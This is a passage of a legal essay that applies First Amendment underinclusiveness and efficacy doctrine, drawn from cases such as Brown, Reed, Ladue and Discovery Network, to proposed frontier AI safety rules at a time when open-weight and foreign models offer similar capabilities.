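# Underinclusiveness and Efficacy When Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Already Widely Available

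## How courts test a rule that covers part of a problem

In American constitutional law, a law is underinclusive when it fails to regulate other speech or conduct that causes the harm lawmakers wanted to prevent. Courts often apply the concept in cases under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". Judges treat a gap in a speech restriction as a warning sign, and they have struck down laws partly because they restricted some speech but not other speech that was equally harmful.

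Lawmakers who want to limit dangerous AI soon face this doctrine because their rules usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (statutes identify them by computing power and sometimes by revenue). People can also get help with a cyberattack or a pathogen from other sources. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run and alter it at home. Foreign developers offer their own chatbots, and search engines lead to much of the same material. If similar help stays available from these sources, a regulated developer can argue that the rule restricts speech without reducing the danger. No court appears to have decided whether that argument defeats a frontier safety rule, so lawyers have to reason by analogy from decisions about yard signs, judicial elections, video games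 and social media.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

How much a gap in a law matters depends on the test a court applies, which depends mostly on whether the law is content based. The Supreme Court explained in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law is content based if it applies to speech because of the speech's topic or message. The ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026), a plain-language guide, adds that laws targeting speech by its function or purpose also count. A ban on picketing outside homes that exempts labor picketing is content based, because police have to know what a picket is about to enforce the ban. A cap on the volume of outdoor concerts is content neutral. Courts also treat a neutral-looking law as content based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with what people were saying.

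Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, presuming them unconstitutional unless the government proves that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, as the Supreme Court restated it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a law stands if it advances important government interests unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Content-based rules on advertising and other commercial speech, however, typically get only intermediate scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech*. Courts apply rational-basis review, the minimum standard for any law, when a law restricts only unprotected speech such as obscenity.

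The level of scrutiny often decides the case. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. It explained that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if almost every law reviewed under it fails. The Court also held that intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to avoid all underinclusiveness.

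Strict scrutiny expressly places the burden of proof on the government, so doubt about whether a law works counts against the law. The Court's usual formula for intermediate scrutiny does not mention a burden, but the government must still justify the law. In a 1981 billboard case, for example, Justice William Brennan voted to strike down San Diego's ordinance because the city had not made the strong showing that a content-neutral ban on a whole medium requires. Intermediate scrutiny still gives the government more latitude than strict scrutiny, because the government need not choose the least restrictive means available.

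A rule that covers only a few AI companies distinguishes between speakers as well as between kinds of speech. Laws that favor some speakers over others draw strict scrutiny when the preference for a speaker reflects a preference about content. The Supreme Court wrote in *TikTok* that such laws avoid strict scrutiny when some special characteristic of the regulated speaker justifies the difference. A legislature that regulates only frontier developers would presumably cite the capability of their models as that characteristic.

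Under these definitions, a rule that forbids a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus looks content based, if the model's answers are speech at all, because the rule is based on topic. A rule that requires developers to guard the parameters of any model above some threshold of computing power looks content neutral because it mentions no topic. Both classifications are rough predictions from the general case law.

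### Too little speech and too much

Ladue, Missouri, a suburb of St. Louis, wanted to limit visual clutter, so it banned signs on residential property. The ban had ten exemptions, which covered for-sale signs, church signs and shop signs in commercial zones, among others. Margaret Gilleo, a resident, violated the ordinance by putting a letter-size sheet reading "For Peace in the Gulf" in an upstairs window.

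The ordinance was arguably underinclusive because it allowed for-sale signs on lawns, which clutter the street about as much as protest signs do. The city answered that there are never many for-sale signs because only a few houses are on the market at any time. The ordinance was arguably overinclusive too, meaning that it restricted speech that does not cause the harm. It covered even a sheet of paper in an upstairs window, which causes hardly any clutter.

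When the case reached the Supreme Court as *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the justices ruled unanimously for Gilleo, but because the city had banned too much speech. It had almost entirely closed off a cheap and important way for people to speak from their own homes. The Court did not base its decision on the exemptions because, if they were the only defect, Ladue could in theory repeal them and ban more signs, leaving Gilleo no better off. Similarly, an AI company that defeats a safety rule because the rule omits open-weight models may face a new rule that includes them in the next legislative session.

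### What a gap is evidence of

In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), a case about judicial candidates who ask for campaign money, the Supreme Court acknowledged that it seems odd for a law to violate free speech by restricting too little of it. The Court explained that the First Amendment contains no separate rule against underinclusive laws. A gap is a "red flag" that matters because of what a court may infer from it. The opinion describes two such inferences, which require different proof.

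The pretext inference is that officials who say they are fighting a harm but leave most of its causes alone may have another motive, such as silencing a speaker they dislike. The textbook example in *Williams-Yulee* is *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), a religious freedom case. A Florida city banned ritual animal sacrifice in the name of public health and animal welfare but failed to regulate a great deal of other conduct that damaged both. In speech cases, the worry is that a restriction and its exemptions together let the government favor one side of a public debate or choose which subjects the public may discuss.

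Under the efficacy inference, a gap in a law's coverage can show that the law does not advance its purpose, even if the legislators had no bad motive. *Williams-Yulee* cites *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), where a state barred newspapers, but not electronic media, from releasing the names of juvenile defendants. Even if the legislators sincerely cared about children's privacy, keeping a name out of the newspaper does very little to protect it when a radio station can broadcast the same name.

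A law can fail on one of these grounds, pretext or inefficacy, and be sound on the other. Suppose a government restricts one AI company shortly after the company criticized it, and leaves equally capable rivals alone. A court could suspect pretext even if the restriction kept dangerous help from some people. Now suppose a legislature acts in good faith to stop chatbots from giving out a certain protocol, but a free open-weight model gives the same protocol to anyone who asks. The rule may still prevent almost no harm. The government has to answer a suspicion of pretext by explaining why it drew the line where it did, and doubts about efficacy with evidence of how much harm the rule prevents given what people can still get elsewhere.

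A lower level of scrutiny probably weakens the inference that a partial rule is ineffective more than the inference that its stated purpose is a pretext. Under *Paxton*, a law reviewed under intermediate scrutiny can leave more of the problem uncovered, which makes an efficacy challenge harder, although the law must still advance the government's interest to some degree. But the Court also described intermediate scrutiny as a check on legislatures that use legitimate-sounding purposes to disguise the suppression of rights, so evidence of pretext should keep most of its force.

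Even when exemptions don't suggest bias, they can weaken the government's case. In *Ladue*, the Supreme Court assumed that the city had no bias against any message, but found that by allowing some signs, the city had conceded that certain messages mattered more than a tidy street. That concession made it harder for the city to argue that tidiness justified banning Gilleo's sign.

Not every omission supports an inference of either kind. The unregulated source has to affect the government's stated interest "in a comparable way", in the words of *Williams-Yulee*, and a state may address a problem step by step. The word "comparable" matters a lot for AI rules. A search engine that returns scattered papers on virology and a model that corrects a novice's failed experiment both supply information about viruses, but they may add very different amounts of danger. AI policy researchers call this added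 danger marginal risk, meaning the risk a model creates beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. A government defending its rule would also have to address the direct-link requirement from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), under which it must show that the restricted speech causes the harm and does not merely accompany it.

### The AI rules at issue

Some proposed safety rules limit outputs, either by forbidding a model to produce certain material or by requiring the developer to install safeguards that prevent it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that effective safety law must include such rules. Engineers do not write the internal rules a model follows when it answers, and they cannot reliably predict its answers, so regulators have to look at the outputs themselves.

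Other rules limit whether a developer may publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or offer the model as a hosted service. Such a limit can be indirect, as in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, explains that the bill would have required a frontier developer to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling weapons that cause mass casualties, or else take precautions against misuse. A developer probably cannot maintain such precautions on a copy that runs on a stranger's computer, so the bill would in effect have restricted open release of any model the developer could not certify. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a more direct limit, under which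 companies would need government approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it, much as aircraft makers and drug companies need approval for their products.

Disclosure duties require a developer to report on a model without restricting the model itself. The White House's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on the development of models that used more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a duty does not depend on keeping information from anyone, so the availability of the same help elsewhere is a weaker objection to it than to an output ban.

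### Whether outputs, weights and code are speech

This matters only if the First Amendment covers what AI developers make. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and about which parts of an AI system it covers.

Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer builds it to produce text on practically any subject, including opinions the developer would reject, and a user asks it a question to get something other than the user's own thoughts. Salib thinks courts would still review rules on outputs, because people have an interest in hearing what a chatbot produces and use it to compose their own speech. But courts would apply either intermediate scrutiny or a looser test that requires only a legitimate and bona fide government interest.

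Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues from readers' rights that chatbot output deserves full First Amendment protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive a Chinese political magazine without having to return a postcard requesting it. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read foreign propaganda, they may also read a chatbot's answer. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control, as a newspaper editor does, when they choose training data and set guardrails.

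Both writers accept that listeners have rights, so the main question is how strong those rights are when the source has none. *Lamont* supports Barthold, but the postcard requirement in that case fell on the reader, while most safety rules would fall on the developer. Barthold's reply relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court reasoned that a legal burden on a bookseller becomes a burden on the public. There is little case law so far. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida rejected a First Amendment argument for dismissing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was not persuaded that the chatbot's words were speech, and the case later settled.

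Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them, but likely doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read. They would also protect many outputs as human speech amplified by a tool. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues nearly the reverse, that the weights of a language model are pure speech because they encode a body of human expression that people selected and arranged, while algorithms are mostly instructions and deserve less protection. Paradis points out that the raw data of a digital image is unreadable too, which is a fair answer to the point about readability. It is less convincing against the other half of the argument in Lawfare, that no person decided what the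 weights would express, because weights can yield text that nobody chose, whereas an image file decodes into a picture somebody chose.

The Supreme Court faced a similar threshold question in *TikTok* and assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The rest of this analysis likewise assumes that some First Amendment protection applies and that courts would use at least intermediate scrutiny. Under rational-basis review, a legislature could regulate one developer at a time, and judges would have little reason to ask what capabilities people could still get from other developers.

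## Brown: violent video games and other violent media

In 2005 California made it illegal to sell or rent violent video games to minors. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. To be covered, a game also had to meet three conditions adapted from obscenity law: appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offend community standards of what is suitable for them, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Covered games had to be labeled "18" on the box. Violators faced a civil fine of up to $1,000, though the law exempted ordinary sales clerks (Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, 2012, *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*).

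The video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law. Two lower courts ruled for them, and so did seven of the nine justices in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion for a five-justice majority. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted against the law only because they found it too vague.

California tried to avoid strict scrutiny by treating violent games sold to children like obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Scalia rejected this argument, writing that a legislature can't create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that the speech does more harm than good. He added that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and gave the example of Hansel and Gretel, who bake their captor in an oven. A legislature that declared dangerous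 chatbot answers unprotected would face the same objection unless it could point to a long tradition of restricting that kind of speech.

### What California had to prove

Under strict scrutiny, the state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. Scalia added, quoting an earlier case, that content-based restrictions are rarely permissible. The Court still uses this standard, and quoted *Brown* on it in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about what Colorado's licensed counselors may say to young clients. Barnett and Blackman (2026) excerpt *Chiles* for students in *Constitutional Law*.

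California admitted that it could not show a "direct causal link" between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that it did not need to under *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). In that case, cable companies challenged a federal law that made them carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that without the law, cable companies would drop many of these stations, some of which would then fail. Nobody could prove this in advance, so the Court was willing to defer to the prediction if Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. Psychologists disagreed about violent games, and California argued that its legislature deserved the same deference in deciding which of them to believe.

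Scalia replied that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California was restricting speech because of its content, so its burden was much higher. The direct-link requirement comes from this higher burden, under which the state bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

The distinction matters a lot for AI because most arguments for frontier safety rules are predictions. If a court classified a rule on securing model weights as content neutral, the government could rely on *Turner* to defend a reasonable forecast. It probably couldn't do that for a rule against explaining how to culture a virus, even if both rules rested on the same forecast.

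California's evidence came mainly from Craig Anderson, a psychologist at Iowa State University, and a few other researchers. Scalia noted that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. Nearly all of the research showed correlation, not causation, and most of the studies had methodological flaws that the researchers admitted. The effects were small. Children who had just played a violent game reported feeling more aggressive, or made louder noises for a few minutes, than children who had played a nonviolent one. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Scalia thought common sense might have predicted that result, and that preventing it was not a compelling interest.

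Proof of causation would not have been enough by itself. Scalia wrote that it "would at least be a beginning". The state also had to show an effect large enough to justify restricting speech.

### Cartoons and a picture of a gun

Scalia then assumed that Anderson was right that violent games make children feel somewhat more aggressive. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effect sizes were "about the same" as those from violence on television. He also admitted that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, when they played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which is rated for everyone, and even when they looked at a picture of a gun.

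This testimony undermined California's causal claim, because an effect that a child can get from a Bugs Bunny cartoon does not look like a serious injury. It also showed, through the state's own expert, that the unregulated media were comparable to the regulated one. If Anderson's studies were sound, television did as much harm as video games and California had left it alone. Otherwise, California had little evidence that video games did any harm. Calvert and colleagues read the opinion as separately requiring the government to show that the speech it restricts has a distinctly different effect from similar speech that it doesn't restrict.

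Scalia thought California was wise not to restrict cartoons, games rated for young children or pictures of guns, but these omissions made the law "wildly underinclusive", which he considered enough on its own to defeat it. He took the underinclusiveness as a sign of pretext, citing *Ladue* and *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a case about a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name. He said California had treated video game sellers worse than booksellers, cartoonists and movie producers without giving a persuasive reason.

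Justice Stephen Breyer tried to show in dissent that games are worse than television. He cited an experiment that found more aggression in children who played a violent game than in children who only watched one, and three studies that found larger effects from games than from television. The American Academy of Pediatrics had also said in 2009 that virtual violence might affect children more profoundly than passive media do. If the majority had accepted this evidence, television would no longer have been a comparable source of harm, and the law's narrow coverage would have looked sensible.

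A government defending a frontier AI rule would need the same kind of evidence about marginal risk, comparing the regulated model with the models and search engines the rule leaves out.

### Aunts, uncles and marginal percentage points

Scalia found another gap, which he said would matter even if games were different from other media. The law let a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, buy the game for the child, and nobody had to check that the adult was a relative. Scalia wrote that this "is not how one addresses a serious social problem," because California was willing to leave what it called dangerous material in children's hands as long as one relative approved.

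Better studies comparing games with television could not have closed this gap, because it concerned access to the games the law did cover. An AI rule would have a similar gap if it forbade chatbots to give certain help with pathogens but exempted any user who ticked a box claiming to be a scientist. A developer could argue that the legislature evidently does not think the help is very dangerous. An exemption for researchers who had been properly vetted would be easier to defend, because it would follow from the rule's purpose.

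California responded to the point about relatives by arguing that the law existed to help parents decide what their children play. Breyer agreed, reasoning that a default rule that parents can override serves both parental authority and child welfare, so the exception was not a fatal gap. Scalia replied that the law was overinclusive as a way of helping parents, because some of the children it covered had parents who did not mind violent games. He added that the industry already had a voluntary system that rated games by age and encouraged shops not to sell the most violent ones to children without a parent's consent. Filling the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control, he concluded, could hardly be a compelling interest.

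Breyer disagreed that the gap was modest. The Federal Trade Commission had found that about 20 percent of children under 17 could still buy games rated for mature players, and nearly half could at one large national chain. When California passed its law, the figure was close to 70 percent. Scalia answered in footnote 9 that some failure is unavoidable, and that about 18 percent of retailers still sold alcohol to underage customers despite long-standing laws against it. More regulation might deter a few more sales, he wrote, but the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced."

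The footnote is useful to AI developers, but it fits some of their arguments better than others. Scalia was comparing the law with what the industry already did voluntarily, and was not discussing other media. The closest AI parallel is a developer whose model already refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, and who argues that a legal duty to refuse would add very little. A developer who points to a rival's open-weight model is making a somewhat different argument, that the law would add little because of what *other* companies do. The footnote's reasoning extends fairly naturally to that argument, since both depend on how much the law improves on the situation without it, but the Court did not say so in *Brown*.

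### Alito's caution and Breyer's deference

Alito agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that judges applying old principles to new technology should make every effort to understand it, should not assume that it is "fundamentally the same as some older thing", and should not hastily dismiss legislators, who may understand its implications better. His example was the scene in *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker with an ax. Someone playing that scene in a realistic game, rather than reading it, might control a character with the player's own face, decide whether to kill, swing the ax and hear it land. Alito thought that most people would experience the two differently, and that the effects on some minors might differ too.

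Scalia, writing for the majority, did not deny that games are a new technology. But he pointed out that the studies in the record examined that technology and still failed to show harm with the certainty that strict scrutiny requires. Alito had said he was not sure whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered constitutionally. Scalia replied that if this was uncertain, the state had plainly not met its burden. He also argued that interactivity was not new, because children had been choosing their own endings in adventure books since at least 1969.

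A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2011) agreed that the law was unconstitutional but argued that the Court had paid too little attention to what is distinctive about interactive media. It asked why *Pong* should count as speech when table tennis does not. A government might raise a similar objection if a developer compared a chatbot to a library. But Scalia's reply to Alito suggests that the government would have to prove that chatbots' new features make them more harmful, not just describe those features.

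Alito also worried that the majority was asking for evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". Calvert and colleagues share this concern and suggest, as Alito did not, that a university ethics board would be very unlikely to approve a study exposing young children to material that might harm them.

Breyer would have upheld the law. He also applied strict scrutiny, but in a form that weighs the damage to speech against the benefit. He saw the damage as modest, since adults could buy any game and children could play any game a parent bought for them. For evidence, he cited studies that followed children over time, laboratory experiments, brain imaging and a review that pooled earlier research. He conceded that experts disputed all of it and that he lacked the training to say who was right, so he would have deferred to the legislature, which had the support of several medical and psychological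 associations.

Scalia answered that most of this research was outside the record, and that a judge who cannot tell whether the studies are right cannot find that they satisfy strict scrutiny. He and Breyer mostly disagreed about who should lose when the science is unsettled. Breyer would let the legislature act on a reasonable reading of disputed evidence, while under the majority's rule a dispute among experts counts against the government.

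Lower courts differ in how strictly they apply that rule. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a divided panel upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before children under 16 can use many social media sites. Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion applied strict scrutiny. It acknowledged that much of the evidence "establishes only correlation" but noted that some experiments pointed to causation. AEI's *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, a think tank commentary, criticizes Clay for not holding Ohio to the direct-link requirement. Clay's reasoning is weak authority because one of the other two judges agreed only with the result and the third dissented. In Nebraska, by contrast, a federal judge blocked a parental-consent law because the early evidence did not show that social media in general was causing widespread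 mental illness, according to AEI's *Another Parental Consent Statute, Another Injunction*.

### Harmful speech and useful restrictions

In *Brown*, Scalia did not distinguish whether the speech causes harm from whether restricting this particular source would reduce the harm. These questions can have different answers, but he had little reason to separate them because Anderson's testimony about television bore on both.

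If researchers had proved that violent games make children attack their classmates, California would have had its direct link. But the law would still have prevented no attacks if children who couldn't buy the games watched violent cartoons instead and attacked their classmates just as often. Alternatively, the effects might add up, so that a child who both watches violent television and plays violent games is more aggressive than one who only watches violent television. Then the law would do some good even if television were just as harmful as games. Scalia did not discuss which possibility was closer to the truth, and he did not need to, because he treated the law's failure to cover other media mainly as evidence about the state's motives.

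An AI developer who points to rival models is raising the question of efficacy. The developer can make this argument without denying that its model's answer is dangerous, and the argument is strongest when the rival's answer is equally dangerous. To contest the direct link, the developer would need different evidence, for example that people who receive the answer still can't use it to cause harm.

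In one way the developer's efficacy argument is stronger than the video game industry's. Exposure to violent media may build up over years, but a person needs a working set of instructions only once. If an unregulated model supplies the full set, restricting other models does nothing to stop that person. The argument is much weaker if the unregulated model supplies only part of the instructions, makes more mistakes or takes more skill to run. California's expert had conceded that television was comparable to video games, and an AI developer can't count on a similar concession.

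The analogy is weakest on the scale of the harm. California was trying to prevent slight, brief changes in how children felt, while a government regulating frontier AI would be trying to prevent mass deaths. If releasing a pathogen would kill a million people, a rule that stopped only one in twenty otherwise successful attempts would save an average of 50,000 lives per attempt. A court could easily find that interest compelling without contradicting Scalia's footnote 9, which was about the last few underage sales of video games. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, predicts that most AI proposals now circulating would fail strict scrutiny, but gives as examples bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Those bans are much closer to California's law than a rule about pathogens is.

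The same difference also makes the direct link harder to prove. Researchers cannot study the victims of a disaster that has not happened, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to test whether a chatbot can help a volunteer start an epidemic. The government would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of how much a model helps novices with separate steps of the process, and under *Brown* the government bears the risk of uncertainty.

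The government's best reply may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Breyer cited. In that case, decided a year before *Brown*, the Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to groups on the State Department's list of terrorist organizations. Breyer had dissented in *Holder*, but he described it accurately enough: the Court applied strict scrutiny and still deferred to the government's judgment about national security. Scalia's opinion in *Brown* does not discuss *Holder*. A government could therefore argue that its predictions about terrorism and weapons deserve the deference that California's predictions about aggression in children did not get.

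## Reed and Discovery Network: signs, newsracks and small effects

Nobody in *Brown* could say how much of children's aggression came from video games and how much from television. Street clutter is easier to count, so in its decisions about signs and newsracks the Supreme Court compared more directly what a law restricts with what it does not restrict.

### A church's signs in Gilbert

The Good News Community Church owned no building, so it held services in elementary schools and other places in or near Gilbert, Arizona. Early each Saturday, members put up 15 to 20 signs with the church's name and the time and place of the next service, and took them down around midday on Sunday. The town cited the church twice for leaving signs up too long, and the second time also for omitting the date of the service. Officials also confiscated a sign. The church and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued, and the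 dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015).

Gilbert required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. The church's signs were "temporary directional signs", which directed people to an event held by a nonprofit group. Political signs were those designed to influence an election. Ideological signs carried any noncommercial message that didn't belong in another category.

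| Type of sign | Maximum size | Maximum number | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 6 square feet | 4 on one property | From 12 hours before the event to 1 hour after |
| Political | 16 square feet on residential property, 32 elsewhere | No limit | From 60 days before a primary to 15 days after the general election |
| Ideological | 20 square feet | No limit | No limit |

Under these rules, the church could not put up a sign for a 9 a.m. Sunday service until 9 p.m. on Saturday, while a neighbor could put up a sign more than three times as large about almost any idea and leave it there for years.

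Gilbert's sign code was content based because the limits on a sign depended on its message, so the town had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The town said the code protected its appearance and traffic safety. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, assumed that both interests were compelling but still found the code "hopelessly underinclusive". The town had to show why directional signs needed stricter limits than the other signs did, not just that they add to clutter.

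Gilbert couldn't show this for either interest. Directional signs were "no greater an eyesore" than ideological ones, yet the town allowed an unlimited number of larger ideological signs. The town also gave no reason to think directional signs were more dangerous to traffic. If anything, Thomas wrote, a sharply worded ideological sign seems more likely to distract a driver than directions to a church meeting.

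Thomas explained that a content-based law faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motives were innocent, because a later official could use it against messages they dislike. He did not accuse the town of disliking the church. A government also cannot avoid strict scrutiny by describing its law as a rule about speakers. Thomas's example was a law that limited the content of newspapers only. A law that limited frontier models' answers about viruses would look similar. The government would then have to explain why the same answer is more dangerous from a frontier model, or show that frontier models give more dangerous answers than other models.

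### The laugh test and the room for safety rules

All nine justices voted against Gilbert, but Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, objected to Thomas's reasoning. She wrote that the town's defense did not pass strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny "or even the laugh test." At oral argument, the town's best explanation for the size limit was that directional signs need to be smaller because they guide travelers along a route, but Kagan did not see how a smaller sign would help travelers find their way.

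Kagan's opinion suggests that a government can also lose under intermediate scrutiny if it has no sensible reason for treating similar speech differently. Most frontier AI rules should do better than Gilbert's code on this point. A threshold based on computing power is crude, but a legislature can at least explain that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

Kagan thought the Court should have struck down Gilbert's code without deciding which level of scrutiny applied. She worried that the majority had endangered thousands of reasonable ordinances, such as those that require permits for permanent signs but exempt ones reading "Hidden Driveway". Towns might have to either repeal helpful exemptions or put up with clutter.

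Thomas replied that towns still had plenty of options. They could regulate the size, materials, lighting and portability of signs regardless of their message, and they could go a long way toward banning signs on public property if they treated all signs alike. He also said that even a content-based ordinance "well might survive strict scrutiny" if it was narrowly tailored to safety. His examples were warnings about hazards on private property, signs directing traffic and street numbers on houses.

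These safety signs differ from Gilbert's ideological signs because allowing them serves the same purpose as limiting other signs. Similarly, a legislature that barred chatbots from helping people make toxic gas could still let them warn users which household cleaners produce it when mixed. A developer would have trouble arguing that this exemption shows the legislature is indifferent to poisoning.

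In *Reed*, Justice Samuel Alito listed further sign rules that he considered content neutral, including rules that distinguish signs on the premises they advertise from signs elsewhere. The Supreme Court later agreed in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, ruling 6–3 that Austin's restriction on off-premises digital signs was content neutral. This is mildly encouraging for AI rules that depend on where or how a model runs, but a rule that depends on what the model tells users would still be content based, as Gilbert's sign code was.

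### Sixty-two newsracks in Cincinnati

In 1989 Cincinnati allowed two companies to install 62 newsracks on its sidewalks for free magazines that were mostly advertisements. Ordinary newspapers already had newsracks there. A year later the city revoked the companies' permits, citing the safety and appearance of its streets. It relied on an old ordinance that prohibited distributing "commercial handbills" on public property. The companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993).

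Because the magazines were commercial speech, the city had to show only a "reasonable fit" between its ban and its interests, rather than satisfy strict scrutiny. The ban would have removed 62 of the 1,500 to 2,000 newsracks on public property, or between 3.1 and 4.1 percent. The Court agreed with the lower courts that the benefit of removing them was small.

Cincinnati answered that every rack it removed made the sidewalks a little safer and more attractive. This was true, but the Court found it insufficient because newspaper racks take up space and look ugly just as advertising racks do. The city's distinction between commercial and noncommercial publications was unrelated to the harm it wanted to reduce. The city also argued that commercial speech was less valuable, and the Court replied that the city had seriously underestimated its value.

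The Court also faulted the city for failing to weigh the costs and benefits carefully. Cincinnati had adopted its handbill ordinance to prevent litter, long before newsracks became a concern. It could have addressed the new problem by regulating the number, size, shape or appearance of all racks. Officials who use an old statute to restrict a new AI model could face similar criticism if they never considered how well the statute fits the danger.

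The city's case had other weaknesses besides the small percentage, and the Court did not set a minimum percentage that a law must achieve. If the 62 racks had been the only ones blocking wheelchair ramps, the city could probably have removed them and left the others alone. Three justices dissented even on the actual facts.

### Relief to a material degree

The Supreme Court explained how much evidence a government needs in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), another commercial speech case. Scott Fane, an accountant, had built a practice in New Jersey by telephoning businesses and arranging meetings to explain his services. He then moved to Florida, which barred accountants from soliciting new clients this way. Florida said it wanted to prevent fraud and preserve accountants' independence. A former chairman of its accountancy board argued that accountants who solicit clients must be short of work,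 and so might "bend the rules" to keep a client.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for eight justices, agreed that Florida's interests were substantial. But the state had to show, with more than "mere speculation or conjecture," that the harms were real and that its restriction would "in fact alleviate them to a material degree." Florida offered no studies or anecdotes, although 21 states had no specific restrictions on solicitation by accountants and could have supplied examples of the fraud it feared.

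This material-degree standard applies to commercial speech, and most chatbot answers are not advertisements. But four justices used nearly the same words about a content-neutral law in *Turner*, the 1994 cable television case. A government would therefore be unwise to assume it could defend a content-neutral AI rule without evidence that the rule works. A content-based rule on noncommercial answers would usually face the stricter test from *Reed*.

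Florida lost because it lacked evidence, not because its rule had exemptions. Two later cases show how exemptions can make a law fail the same standard.

In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), the Court considered a federal law that prohibited brewers from printing the alcohol content on beer labels unless a state required it. The government said the law prevented "strength wars", in which brewers would compete for customers by selling stronger beer. The Court accepted this as a substantial interest. But federal rules let brewers state the alcohol content in advertisements except in states that prohibited it, and at most 18 states did. Thomas, writing for the Court, thought advertisements would have more influence than labels in a strength war. Federal law also allowed distillers to print the alcohol content on spirits, required winemakers to print it on wines above 14 percent, and let brewers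 signal a strong beer by calling it "malt liquor".

Thomas concluded that the label ban could not materially reduce strength wars because of the "overall irrationality" of a scheme in which other parts of the same statute counteracted the ban. A similar problem could arise with AI if a government forbade chatbots to explain a laboratory technique but required the scientists it funds to publish it online. The chatbot's developer could then argue that the restriction achieves little because of the government's own policy.

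The government also noted that no strength war had broken out in the six decades since Congress passed the law. Thomas answered that any number of factors could explain this. A government could face the same objection if it defended an AI rule by pointing out that no one had used a chatbot to start an epidemic since the rule took effect.

In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999), broadcasters challenged a federal ban on radio and television advertising for private casinos. The ban applied even in Louisiana, where such casinos were legal. Congress had exempted state lotteries and casinos run by Native American tribes or by state and local governments. The government admitted that tribal casinos offered "precisely the same types of gambling" as private ones. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforced the ban, let some private casinos promise "Vegas-style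 excitement" but objected to the phrase "Vegas style games".

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the ban was "so pierced by exemptions and inconsistencies" that the government could not hope to save it. He also doubted that advertising for private casinos added much to total gambling. Some of it probably increased gambling, but much of it would merely persuade gamblers to visit one casino rather than another. Any reduction in gambling the ban achieved might also be smaller than the growth in gambling at tribal casinos, which Congress was encouraging.

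Stevens's point about gamblers choosing between casinos is the closest parallel in these cases to the argument about rival AI models, since an attacker refused by one chatbot may switch to another.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined Stevens's opinion but added that the same exemptions might be constitutional if Congress regulated gambling itself instead of advertising, for example by limiting bets or credit. Legislatures may usually reform an industry one step at a time. The Court had made a related point in *Coors*, where it noted that the government could limit the alcohol in beer. An AI developer could similarly argue that a government worried about pathogens should first require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Such a law would regulate sales, so gaps in it would raise much less of a First Amendment problem. A government that restricted chatbots instead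 would need to explain why screening was not enough.

### Whether a few AI developers are like 62 newsracks

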